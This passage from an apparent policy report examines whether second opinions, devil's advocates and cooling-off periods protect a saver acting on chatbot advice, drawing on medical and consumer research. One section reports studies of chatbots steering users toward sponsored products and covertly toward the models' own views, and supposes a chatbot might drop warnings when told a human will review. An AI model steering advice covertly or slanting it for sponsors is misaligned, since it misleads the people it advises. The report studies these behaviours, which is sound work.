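More discussion doesn't fully solve the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals all the facts, including the ones that should have changed their minds. Many kept their first choice because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important and believable. The order in which people learn facts therefore matters. A planner who starts with Denise's account, likes the plan, and only later sees the restaurant's books may discount what the books show.

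Denise's decision could easily be a hidden profile. Suppose her sister knows that the nephew has closed a restaurant before, the nephew knows that the lease ends in eighteen months, and the planner knows what the withdrawal would cost in tax. Each fact alone sounds manageable, and only someone who knew all three would see how weak the plan is. The chat contains none of them, because Denise didn't know them or didn't think to mention them. If the planner only reads the chat and talks it through with her, they will discuss the information they already share. A review rule should therefore require the planner to consult sources outside the chat, in this case the lease, the accounts and the sister.

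These experiments probably exaggerate how often this matters. The researchers designed the tasks so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, whereas in ordinary decisions the facts everyone knows often point to the right one. They also made sure that someone in the group had the missing fact, which in real life may be only in a landlord's files.

### Real and assigned disagreement

Groups do better on hidden profiles when their members disagree at the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Those that began by disagreeing found the right one more often, even when no member had initially favoured that candidate. Disagreement made them talk longer and discuss more of the facts.

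An organisation that wants this benefit can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever their own view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three versions of this role with a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter prompted people to think of more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a companion study that year, a devil's advocate led people to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. They knew the advocate was playing a role, and seem to have used the objections to practise defending their own position.

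Role-played opposition is still better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Denise should ask her chatbot for the strongest case against the restaurant, since this is free and takes a minute. But she will know that she requested the objections and that the chatbot will withdraw them if she asks.

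A person who might really say no is harder to find, particularly if Denise chooses the reviewer, since she would naturally pick the planner who helped her sister open a bakery. A provider could avoid this by drawing the reviewer from a panel, as long as the panel wasn't full of people who object to everything. Denise would learn nothing from an objection that comes every time, so she needs a reviewer whose answer she can't predict.

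### First advisers who know that a second opinion is available

Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, found that the first adviser's advice often gets worse when the adviser knows a review is coming, although the expectation of review might be expected to improve it (the sentinel effect).

In one experiment, advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled in. The advisee saw only nine of the dots and could win $5 by estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. The first adviser knew the true number but had a conflict of interest, earning $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was too high by 100 or more. The second adviser hadn't been told the true number and earned money only if the advisee was accurate.

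First advisers who knew about the second adviser overstated the number by 173 dots on average. Those who worked alone or didn't know about the second adviser overstated it by 105. The ones who knew also admitted to caring more about their own payoff and less about helping. The next two experiments, with new participants, varied what the second opinion cost and how good it was:

| Experiment | Second opinion | First adviser's average overstatement | Advisees who were accurate |
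|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 112 dots | 22% |
| 2 | Optional, for $2 | 173 dots | 40% |
| 2 | Free and automatic | 183 dots | 44% |
| 3 | From someone told the true number, for 50 cents | 70 dots | 80% |
| 3 | From someone told the true number, for $3 | 115 dots | 46% |
| 3 | From someone who saw the grid for ten seconds, for 50 cents | 142 dots | 16% |
| 3 | From someone who saw the grid for ten seconds, for $3 | 157 dots | 9% |

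Sah and Loewenstein think the second adviser gave the first one an excuse to exaggerate. If the advisee can go elsewhere, the relationship starts to feel like a sale, in which everyone looks after themselves. First advisers used this excuse even when the advisee had to pay for the second opinion and might not buy it. They stayed fairly honest only when the second adviser was both expert and cheap, presumably because the advisee would then discover the exaggeration.

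Advisees still gained from the second opinion overall. In the second experiment, those who had access to one were about twice as likely to be accurate, even though the first adviser's advice was worse. But people who paid $3 for the opinion of someone who had seen the grid for ten seconds were no more accurate than those who kept their money, and ended up with an average of $0.50 instead of $3.43. People who trusted the first adviser more were also less likely to buy a second opinion, which would make it harder for a voluntary scheme to reach Denise.

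The increase in bias is not very robust. In the fourth experiment, with 632 pairs, none of the advisers knew the true number, and a second opinion raised the average overstatement from 46 dots to 70, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The increase disappeared when advisers thought the advisee might return for further rounds and could switch to another adviser. Most human advisers hope for repeat business, so the one-off experiments may overstate the problem.

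An honest adviser may also change their advice when they expect the client to get a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser who knows roughly what a client's chatbot will recommend and adjusts their own recommendation in the opposite direction. Suppose the planner thinks Denise should hold 50% of her savings in shares, Denise thinks 60%, the chatbot thinks 70%, and she gives equal weight to every opinion she has. If she is certain to ask the chatbot, the planner has to recommend 20% to bring her to 50%. If there is only an even chance that she will ask it, the best recommendation is about 34%, which leaves her at 47% if she doesn't ask and 55% if she does.

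Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this strategy on 69 people making forecasts, and it reduced their errors but didn't eliminate them. It might help Denise too, but 34% isn't what the planner believes, and anyone who later compares the planner's advice with the chatbot's will see a bigger disagreement than there is.

### Whether an AI adviser would do the same

An AI adviser can have a conflict of interest. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models whose instructions gently favoured a sponsor, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and found that the best short request from the user cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to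 zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request costs far less than a human reviewer, but it only helps users who think to make it.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, so advice can be slanted even when no advertiser influences it. Competition may add to the problem, since *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models became misaligned when researchers trained them to compete for an audience.

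We can only infer whether a chatbot's advice would get worse if it were told that a second opinion was available. Denise might well mention in the chat that she is seeing her planner on Tuesday. A model that has learned from human writing could then leave out the warnings, as a careless colleague does when somebody else will deal with them. But Sah and Loewenstein's advisers seem to have needed an excuse to go on thinking well of themselves, and it isn't clear that a chatbot needs one. Shehata and Li found that some models change their answers when told that others have looked at a problem, but those models were conforming to a wrong answer, which is a different failure from leaving out warnings.

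The finding applies more directly to the people who run the chatbot. If the law required a human check on every large transfer, a company could rely on the planner to catch mistakes and spend less on finding them itself. The experiments suggest that the company would be least tempted to do this if reviewers were expert and cheap to consult, and if customers learned what the reviewers found and could switch to another chatbot.

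A researcher could easily test the chatbot itself by asking it the same question many times, telling it in half of the trials that a financial planner will check the plan, and comparing the amounts it recommends and the risks it mentions. Until someone does this, Denise loses little by not telling the chatbot about Tuesday.

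## Trials and programme records of medical second opinions

The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment exaggerated more when they knew that a second adviser was available. By contrast, doctors seem to recommend fewer operations when they expect a colleague to check their decisions. Medicine has decades of experience with second opinions on real surgery rather than grids of dots, including one large randomised trial. Most of the other medical evidence is much weaker because it lacks a comparable group of patients who did not get a second opinion.

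### A trial in 34 maternity hospitals

*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico, grouped into matched pairs. One hospital in each pair, chosen at random, had to obtain a second opinion before every non-emergency caesarean, while the other carried on as usual. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 births.

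London describes the review in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, a digest of the trial. A doctor who had decided on a caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank, who applied written guidelines and discussed the case. The first doctor then made the final decision. The review was not strictly independent, because the second doctor already knew what the first wanted to do.

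The researchers had hoped to cut caesareans by 25%. The rate fell by 7.3% overall relative to the comparison hospitals, and by 12.6% for caesareans performed during labour. About one birth in four had been by caesarean before the trial, so the absolute change was small. Cochrane's *Non-clinical interventions for reducing unnecessary caesarean section*, a 2018 evidence review, puts it at 19 fewer caesareans per 1,000 births. Cochrane rates this evidence as high certainty, though the plausible range runs from 1 to 38.

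Althabe and colleagues found no sign that the policy harmed anyone. Stillbirths, newborn deaths, mothers' deaths and intensive care admissions changed about equally in both groups of hospitals. This is reassuring because caesareans for fetal distress fell by 22%, and preventing a necessary one could be disastrous. Deaths were probably too rare for the trial to rule out a small increase.

This result is more useful than a count of changed decisions. Caesareans carry risks such as bleeding and infection, so if doctors performed fewer of them and mothers and babies did no worse, most of the avoided operations were probably unnecessary. Even if every caesarean had required a second opinion, doctors would have held about 13 consultations for each operation avoided. Thirteen consultations with a colleague in the same hospital cost little, whereas 13 reviews by a financial planner, at the $200 assumed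 earlier, would cost $2,600.

### Few reversals, fewer operations

Doctors obtained the required second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The second doctor agreed with the first in 96% of cases, and the consultation changed the decision in 2%, or about half of the cases in which the doctors disagreed.

Two reversals per 100 can't account for a 7.3% fall, so most of the reduction must have come from caesareans that doctors never proposed. There are two likely reasons they held back. One is the sentinel effect, where a doctor attending a slow labour might wait another hour rather than justify an operation to a senior colleague. The other is that the guidelines taught doctors when a caesarean was unnecessary, which they would have applied whether or not anyone was checking.

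Cochrane's review also covers another set of hospitals, where doctors received guidelines along with audit and feedback, meaning that someone examined their past caesareans and reported back to them. Caesareans fell by 1.8 percentage points, almost the same as in the trial, although nobody had to consult a colleague before operating. This suggests that the conversation before each operation wasn't essential. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the guidelines from the sentinel effect, because doctors in both arrangements had new guidelines and knew that somebody would look at their decisions. A trial that gave some hospitals the guidelines alone could separate them.

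A large hidden effect is the best explanation for the trial's result, but it is also possible that reversals alone produced the reduction, which would be simpler. Reversals could have produced a 2% reduction, which is within the plausible range of 0.2% to 14.5%.

The policy may also have had less effect because doctors in the comparison hospitals were already asking each other for advice. Among women whose doctors planned a caesarean, similar proportions in both groups knew that the doctor had consulted a colleague. Of those who knew, 90% said that knowing made them feel better.

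Before seeing the results, 87% of doctors in the hospitals with the policy considered it feasible in public hospitals, but only 41% did in private ones. London doesn't report their reasons, but a doctor in private practice may be more worried about upsetting a paying patient. A company that sells AI advice could have the same worry about its customers.

### Compulsory second opinions before surgery in the United States

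American insurers took up second opinions in the 1970s, mainly to avoid paying for unnecessary surgery. *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, traces their rise and decline. In 1972, Eugene McCarthy, a doctor in New York, set up a programme for a union benefit fund. Two years later he reported that the second doctor had disagreed with 18.7% of recommendations for surgery (the non-confirmation rate), and calculated that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar it cost.

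These figures attracted interest in Congress, which was looking for ways to control health spending. In 1976 Massachusetts made second opinions compulsory for certain operations under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The research firm Abt Associates later evaluated the programme for the federal government and credited it with reducing surgery by 20% and saving about $1 million a year. Abt also examined voluntary second opinions in Medicare, the scheme for older people, and found that they did not save money because too few patients used them.

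The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes the difference to the sentinel effect. Surgeons in a compulsory programme know that a colleague will see every recommendation, while those in a voluntary one can expect most patients not to seek a second opinion, so they have little reason to change what they recommend.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Later records from three states show that about half the patients who received an objection had the operation anyway. If second doctors in Massachusetts had objected to 18.7% of operations, as McCarthy's did, and half of those patients had gone ahead, the objections would have cut surgery by about 9%, less than half of the reported 20% fall. However, the calculation combines figures from different programmes, and some of the fall may have had nothing to do with second opinions.

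By 1990, 14 states had compulsory programmes, and second doctors were objecting much less often. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's companion report, *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, the average non-confirmation rate in the eight states with recent data was 4.9%. State rates ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan.

### Objections that block payment

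Of those eight states, Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota had the lowest non-confirmation rates, and all three refused to pay for an operation if the second doctor objected. The other five paid regardless. In three of the five, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, about half the patients whose second doctor objected had the surgery anyway.

One possible reason is that second doctors hesitate to object when an objection would prevent the patient from having the operation. Surgeons may also be more careful about what they recommend when an objection would cost them the fee, so second doctors see fewer doubtful cases. The mix of operations probably mattered too. Oregon required a second opinion before every non-urgent inpatient operation, including many that hardly any doctor would dispute, while most states listed only a few procedures. Eight states are too few to separate these explanations.

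This pattern makes it harder to choose between advisory and binding review. In the counting model, the planner objected equally often under both. A real planner with the power to block Denise's transfer might object only in the clearest cases, partly to avoid complaints. Binding review could then stop fewer plans, both bad and good, than the model predicts.

States also differed on how independent the second doctor had to be. Seven barred the second doctor from performing the proposed operation, while six allowed it, so a surgeon there could approve an operation and then earn the fee for it. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Michigan, Massachusetts and New Jersey had some of the strictest rules and were among the states with high non-confirmation rates, which is consistent with independent doctors objecting more. But Colorado had equally strict rules and a low rate,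 so independence can't fully explain the differences between states.

### Why second-opinion programmes lost support

The programmes looked less worthwhile as second doctors objected less often. Private insurers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the early savings were no longer possible because second doctors usually confirmed the first recommendation. Michigan ended its programme in 1990, partly because half the patients ignored objections. Officials there also thought that surgeons had got used to review and changed their habits, so the requirement had been effective but was no longer needed.

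However, a low non-confirmation rate can be a sign of success. Suppose surgeons in one state would recommend 1,000 operations a year without review, but recommend only 800 when review is compulsory. Second doctors object to 5% of these, or 40, and half of those 40 patients decide against the operation. Review has prevented 220 operations, but the state's records show only 20. An official who judged the programme by its records might close it, and surgeons could gradually go back to recommending the other 200.

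A programme that does almost nothing could produce the same 5%, either because second doctors approve operations without examining them properly or because the first recommendations were already sound. Officials can't tell either of these from a strong sentinel effect by looking at the non-confirmation rate. They would have to compare how much surgery people had with and without the programme, and then check whether those who avoided an operation were better off.

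Only three of the 14 states had evaluated their programmes recently, and the results were mixed. Colorado found lower rates of surgery for the two procedures it examined. Wisconsin's programme saved money, according to a 1981 evaluation, but only broke even in one from 1985. The third state's evaluation found that its programme reduced surgery, but the savings clearly outweighed the costs for only one of the first two procedures studied.

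In 1983 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended a compulsory second-opinion programme. In 1986 the federal government proposed to require second opinions in state Medicaid programmes, exempting states whose other methods worked as well. After collecting the 1990 data, the Office advised the government to withdraw the proposal because it concluded that the evaluations were too few and too inconsistent to justify a national requirement. The evaluations also provided no standard for deciding whether a state's alternative was good enough.

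In an independent review of the literature on surgical second-opinion programmes, Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) found every study inadequate in its control group, its measures of cost and outcome, or its size and duration. They concluded that the value of the programmes "remains an open question".

The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) shows how a missing control group can exaggerate a programme's effect. It mainly covers prior review, in which an insurer examines a case before agreeing to pay for it. In one company's analysis, days in hospital fell by 14% among groups with prior review, but they also fell by 7% among similar groups without it. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the effect look twice as large. Second-opinion studies in the private sector were even less likely to have a comparison group, so savings as large as those in Massachusetts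 deserve some scepticism.

Feldstein, Wickizer and colleagues, whose work the Institute of Medicine describes, found that prior review lowered hospital admissions by 13%. The drop happened once, and afterwards use and costs grew about as fast as before. Only groups that already used a lot of care showed significant reductions. This fits the net-benefit model, in which review has the greatest net benefit where bad decisions are common.

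### Patients who look for a second doctor

Many patients seek a second opinion on their own initiative. *Who gets second opinions?* found that 19% of Americans who had visited a doctor in the previous year had received one, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion in 1994. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of such patients. They were more often women, and tended to be middle-aged, better educated and wealthier. Most wanted more information or reassurance, and some had become dissatisfied with their first doctor.

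Their second doctors disagreed far more often than those in the compulsory programmes. In studies covering a range of illnesses, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%. The rest included diagnoses that the second doctor clarified. For cancer, Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, reports that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or expected outcome in 12 to 69% of cases, and considers the range too wide for firm conclusions.

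In a lung cancer study of 188 patients, disagreements between doctors might have had a major impact for 28% of the patients. Greenfield and colleagues, citing this study, put the figure at up to 58% of cases, but 58% was the share of disagreements that might have had a major impact.

Patients who seek a second opinion also differ from those who don't, a problem known as self-selection. Suppose 1,000 patients are advised to have surgery and the advice is wrong for 100 of them. Patients often sense when something is wrong, so 60% of those given wrong advice seek a second opinion, compared with 20% of the others. Second doctors then review 60 wrong recommendations and 180 right ones. Even if they made no mistakes, they would disagree with 25% of the recommendations they reviewed, although only 10% of all the recommendations were wrong.

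Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 prostate cancer patients in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases when a urologist had asked for it and 25% when the patient had. An expert who feels unsure about a case may be better at choosing what to send for review than the person whose decision it is.

Self-selection could work in the opposite direction with AI advice, because people whose chatbot has flattered them may feel less need to ask anyone else. Suppose only 10% of people with a bad plan seek a second opinion, compared with 20% of people with a good one. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 of them bad, a planner would see 10 bad plans and 180 good ones. Even a planner who caught every bad plan would object to only about 5% of the plans they saw, so the AI would look quite safe although 90 bad plans had gone ahead unchecked.

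### Knee replacements in Bavaria

German law gives patients the right to a second opinion before certain operations. In a pilot programme run by the largest public health insurer in Bavaria and a university hospital in Munich, patients whose doctors had recommended a knee replacement could see an experienced knee surgeon. *Effects of a medical second opinion programme on patients' decision* (Weigl, Pietzner and colleagues, 2021) studied 141 of these patients. The surgeon recommended that 40% have an operation soon, that another 40% have one later if the knee got worse, and that 20% not have one.

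It would be easy to conclude that the surgeon rejected 60% of the first recommendations. But many first doctors had not recommended an immediate operation either. The researchers had details of the first doctor's timing for 111 patients:

| First doctor's advice | Patients | Second doctor: operate soon | Second doctor: only if it gets worse | Second doctor: no operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate within months or sooner | 60 | 27 | 25 | 8 |
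| Operate if it gets worse, or at some point | 51 | 17 | 23 | 11 |

The second surgeon recommended waiting or no operation for 33 of the 60 patients whose first doctor had wanted to operate within months, but recommended operating soon for 17 of the 51 whose first doctor had seen less urgency. The surgeon told only 24% of patients who already had a date for surgery that they needed it soon. Weigl and colleagues suggest that these patients had read about the operation after booking it and begun to have doubts.

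Before the appointment, 46 of the 137 patients who answered wanted surgery, 35 did not, and 56 were undecided. Afterwards, more than 70 wanted it, including half of those who had been undecided, even though the surgeon had told most patients to wait or not to have it. Patients weren't asked when they wanted surgery, so some of those told to wait may have meant that they would have it eventually.

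Only nine of the 81 patients who already had a preference switched to the opposite one. That is discouraging for a reviewer facing Denise, who has wanted to invest in the restaurant for a year. A planner might be more useful to her while she was still undecided.

Patients' confidence in their decision rose from 5.4 to 7.8 out of 10, and almost all of them rated the programme as good or very good. Confidence doesn't show that the decision was right. The surgeon's recommendations are a better sign, because they varied with the severity of joint damage on X-rays and with how much the knee affected the patient's quality of life, both of which German guidelines tell doctors to consider.

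Weigl and colleagues asked patients what they had decided straight after the appointment and did not find out who later had surgery. The second surgeon also knew what the first doctor had recommended, which may have increased agreement. According to Weigl and colleagues, reviewers in another German programme, who didn't see patients in person, agreed with only 26% of recommendations for knee surgery. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) also describes a large gap between first and second recommendations.

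### Conflicting results for spinal surgery

Back operations are well suited to second opinions because surgeons often disagree about them and the benefit is frequently doubtful. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies, none of them randomised and 11 of them of poor quality. The share of second opinions that confirmed the need for surgery ranged from 0 to 83%.

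Part of this range comes from how researchers define agreement. Epstein, a neurosurgeon, agreed with other surgeons' recommendations in 83% of cases in a 2011 study but only 39% in a 2013 study. Agreement in the first study was about whether an operation was necessary, while in the second Epstein also had to consider its type and extent right. A planner who thinks Denise should invest $20,000 in the restaurant instead of $210,000 could likewise count as agreeing or disagreeing with her.

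Two American insurers tried almost the same policy with opposite results. Both required patients with back pain to see a physiatrist, a doctor who treats such problems without surgery, before seeing a spine surgeon. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the surgery rate fell by 29%, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members. In the study by Goodman and colleagues, the rate rose by about 9% between 2008 and 2013, from 68 to 74 operations per 100,000 people.

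The physiatrists in the successful programme worked at specialist centres that met the insurer's criteria, whereas any physiatrist could take part in the other. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that a second person helps much more when that person is skilled. But timing may also explain the difference. In Goodman's study, surgery had fallen by about 9% by 2011 before it climbed back, and Fox's data ended in 2010. Both programmes may have led some patients to postpone an operation they eventually had.

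Any review requirement may delay a decision rather than prevent it, and a short study can miss the difference. If Denise's planner talks her out of investing in the restaurant in March and she invests the following year, a study that ended in December would count her as a success. The delay may still be useful, because by then she would know whether the restaurant had survived. But delay can also be expensive. In Goodman's study, spending on patients before surgery rose by 83%, with injections, hospital stays and prescription drugs among the main causes.

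### Changed advice and better outcomes

Second opinions can change many patients' treatment without improving it on average. Suppose two doctors choose between surgery and physiotherapy, and each makes the right choice 80% of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and each will be right in half of those. If every patient followed the second doctor, almost a third would get a different treatment, but the choice would be right no more often than before. Following the second doctor helps only if that doctor is more accurate or has better information, or if the disagreement prompts the two doctors to work out why they differ.

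Second opinions can push patients towards more aggressive treatment. Jahanzeb describes a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer in which recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, including for low-risk disease. Men leaning towards surgery may have chosen surgeons who favoured it.

Agreement between doctors isn't always sincere either. In interviews that Jahanzeb cites, Dutch cancer specialists said they sometimes kept quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. A planner who depends on referrals from an AI company would have a similar reason to play down small faults in the AI's advice.

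*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) is one of the more careful attempts to judge whether changes resulting from second opinions are improvements. Pairs of specialists examined the records of 120 patients who had come to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, for a second opinion. They expected the second opinion to help 42 patients, harm two and make no difference to the other 76. Eleven of the 42 could expect a better chance of recovery or survival, and the rest would mostly avoid side effects or unnecessary treatment. Twenty-one would have less surgery or none, and six would have more.

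Review can harm patients, as it did in these two cases. One patient received what the specialists considered a worse course of chemotherapy. The other's treatment did not change, but the delay led to a bleeding tumour and a blood transfusion.

The ratio of forty-two patients helped to two harmed is far better than the planner's in the counting model, but it is based on the outcomes the specialists expected rather than those that occurred. The specialists also worked at the centre that had given the second opinions, which could have biased their judgements. Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues took steps to reduce this bias and warned against treating the result as a firm rate. The two specialists in each pair nearly always agreed on whether the change mattered, but specialists who use the same centre's methods can make the same mistakes.

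Ferreira and colleagues found no study of spinal surgery that compared the health of patients who had and had not received a second opinion. In one study, a year later, patients whom the second doctors had steered away from surgery had similar levels of pain and disability to those who had surgery. But nearly three-quarters of the participants had dropped out by then, and their data could easily have changed the result.

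### Advisers who respond to being checked

In the caesarean trial and the American programmes, most of the effect of review may have come from doctors changing their advice before the reviewer said anything. This can happen only if the first adviser knows about the check and has a reason to care about the result. A surgeon sees the same colleagues every week, remembers an embarrassing objection and applies the lesson to the next patient.

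Denise's chatbot does none of this by default. It receives her planner's objection only if she types it in, and even then the objection will at most affect her own conversations, so somebody else who asks about a nephew's restaurant the next day will get the same advice. Without a sentinel effect, second opinions can have an effect only by reversing individual decisions, and they reversed few. In the caesarean trial, they reversed 2% of decisions. In the American states, a non-confirmation rate of 4.9%, with half the patients ignoring the objection, would have stopped about 2.5% of operations.

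Those figures may be too low for AI advice, because they come from doctors who had already adapted to review and because AI-advised plans may contain more mistakes than surgeons' recommendations. McCarthy's early rate of 18.7% might be a better guide to what planners would find in a field that nobody has checked. If half the savers acted on the objections, about 9% of plans would change.

The company behind the chatbot could respond to planners' objections by changing the chatbot's advice. The platform in Baldinger's study changed its assistant's instructions and then changed them back within about a month, so a company can alter the advice all its users receive much faster than a health department can retrain its surgeons. But the company would need some reason to act on the objections, and it would have to learn about them, which it wouldn't if planners told only their clients. A review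 scheme could require planners to report what they objected to and why, and a regulator could publish the results for each chatbot.

People who take the advice might also change their behaviour if they expect a review. In the caesarean trial, the doctor both gave the advice and made the decision, whereas in Denise's case the chatbot advises and she decides. If she knows from the start that she will have to explain the restaurant to a planner, she may ask her nephew for his accounts before the meeting, or ask the chatbot harder questions. She could also spend the evening rehearsing her case with it. The medical studies cannot show which she would do, because none measured how patients prepared.

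A pilot scheme for AI advice would therefore need to consider more than the planners' objections. It could randomly assign a pension provider's customers to compulsory review or no review, tell the review group about it before they start planning, and record every transfer they request or abandon. Following both groups for several years would show whether review had prevented bad transfers or only postponed them.

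Such a scheme would also need written standards for the planners, as in the caesarean trial. For a pension, these might cover the tax on withdrawals, the share of savings in one investment and the income left if that investment fails. The standards would be useful even without the planners, because a company could build them into its chatbot and a saver could read them. Standards for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage would be much harder to write.

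## Surveys, experiments and policy evaluations of cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period costs less than a second opinion because it needs no reviewer, but it relies on Denise changing her own mind. How well it protects her depends on where the money is during the period and what happens if she does nothing.

| Rule | Where the money is during the period | If Denise does nothing |
|---|---|---|
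| Cancellation right | Already transferred | The transfer stands |
| Waiting period | Still in her pension | The transfer goes ahead when the wait ends |
| Waiting period with a duty to confirm | Still in her pension | The transfer lapses |

### How often buyers cancel

American buyers have had cancellation rights since the 1960s, mainly to protect them from door-to-door sellers who stayed until the householder signed. Buyers usually have three days to cancel. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a 2010 telephone survey of businesses that had to offer this right. Of the 1,875 firms called, 200 agreed to answer, mostly home-improvement contractors and a few gyms. Of those 200, 155 gave customers written notice of the right.

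Of the firms that gave notice, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% of firms reported a cancellation rate of 10% or more.

Buyers seem more likely to cancel when firms tell them about the right in person. Among firms that gave only written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of firms that also mentioned the right aloud. But firms chose whether to mention it, and contractors who worry less about cancellations may be more willing to do so. One firm said it avoided the subject because mentioning it might prompt a cancellation. Even among firms that mentioned the right aloud, only 43% had a cancellation rate of at least 1%.

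These figures are sellers' own estimates. Sovern also suspects that the firms that answered were more conscientious than the rest, so their customers may have had less to regret.

In 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, surveyed more than 1,400 people, many of whom had recently bought something at home or at work. None had used the three-day right to cancel. Most were very satisfied with their purchase, and only seven said they had been unhappy before the goods arrived. About four in five received the goods after the right to cancel had expired. Most of the few dissatisfied buyers did nothing, and about a quarter of those who did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

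Recent Australian figures suggest that many buyers are unhappy with their purchases, so low cancellation rates may not mean that buyers are content. *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, published in July 2026 by Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports that about 40% of people who had bought from an uninvited seller in the previous two years had regretted a purchase. Australian law gives such buyers ten business days to cancel. Some presumably regretted the purchase only after that period, and some didn't know they could cancel, since only 63% of salespeople had mentioned it.

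### Why people keep what they signed for

Psychologists offer three main explanations for why buyers with doubts don't cancel. One is that people value things more once they own them. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers handed out coffee mugs and candy bars at random and then offered to swap them. About nine in ten people refused, whichever item they had. If ownership made no difference, about half would have swapped. Other experiments found a similar effect when people held only a coupon for something, so Denise may feel that part of the restaurant is hers as soon as she signs.

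Inertia also makes buyers more likely to keep a purchase, because they have to write or phone to cancel it. People who buy something thinking they can always cancel tend to overestimate how likely they are to do so.

The third explanation is consistency. Cancelling means admitting a mistake, and people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. In one study that Sovern cites, people rated a horse more highly after predicting that it would win.

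Sovern's results suggest that psychology only partly explains why buyers don't cancel. A spoken reminder seems to have mattered, which it shouldn't have if buyers kept their purchases only because they were attached to them. Some buyers probably never read the notice.

Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia tested a right to cancel against a duty to confirm in an online survey of 759 consumers. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, gives an account of the study, and Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) sets out its headline results. Participants made a choice and later had a chance to reconsider:

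- Nobody who had to make contact to change their decision did so.
- Nobody who had to make contact to confirm it did so either.
- When the seller contacted people and asked, 30% switched to the alternative and 70% kept their first choice.

If 100 real buyers behaved like these participants and did nothing, all 100 sales would stand under a right to cancel, but all 100 would end under a duty to confirm, including about 70 that the buyers would have kept if someone had asked.

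Real buyers would probably be less passive, because someone who badly wants solar panels will pick up the phone. The 30% figure doesn't show that those people's first choice was a mistake. Harrison takes the switching to mean they preferred the alternative, but a call asking whether they are sure can itself create doubt. The Consumer Action Law Centre, which commissioned the study, campaigns for a duty to confirm. Still, the finding that people rarely act without a prompt is consistent with Sovern's survey.

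### Whether cancellation rights improve selling

A cancellation right might also have a sentinel effect if sellers put less pressure on customers who can cancel. A low cancellation rate would then be as ambiguous as a low non-confirmation rate among surgeons.

When the Federal Trade Commission held hearings on its cooling-off rule in the early 1970s, officials from several states that already had cancellation laws reported that complaints had fallen sharply. One Utah adviser said many disreputable dealers had left the state. But in Michigan, only seven of 68 people who complained about door-to-door sales had asked the seller to cancel in time.

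The 1981 survey also compared people who had bought by telephone in states with and without a right to cancel such sales. About 77% were very satisfied in states with the right, and 70% in states without it. The samples were small. People in states without the right were also slightly more likely to believe they had it, so the law is unlikely to have made buyers feel more protected.

Sovern doubts that cancellations are common enough to deter a dishonest seller. In the earlier example, where the seller makes $300 on a completed contract and loses $100 on a cancelled one, a 1% cancellation rate costs the seller an average of only $4 per contract. More than four-fifths of the firms that answered Sovern's question about costs said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

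This argument doesn't completely rule out deterrence. A seller may keep cancellations at 1% because pushing harder would raise them to 20%. The rule may also have changed very little because most firms already let customers cancel. In another 1981 survey, 81% of the executives who knew their company's practice before the federal rule said that customers could already cancel.

Sellers can use the right to cancel to persuade people to buy. Harrison said in The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016) that this tactic is part of sales training, and Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn’t work* describes the right as false reassurance. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought that buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel, while 58% thought it made no difference. A chatbot could have the same effect unintentionally. If Denise hesitates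 over the gold and asks whether she can undo the transfer, "yes, within fourteen days" is a correct and helpful answer, but it may also persuade her to sign.

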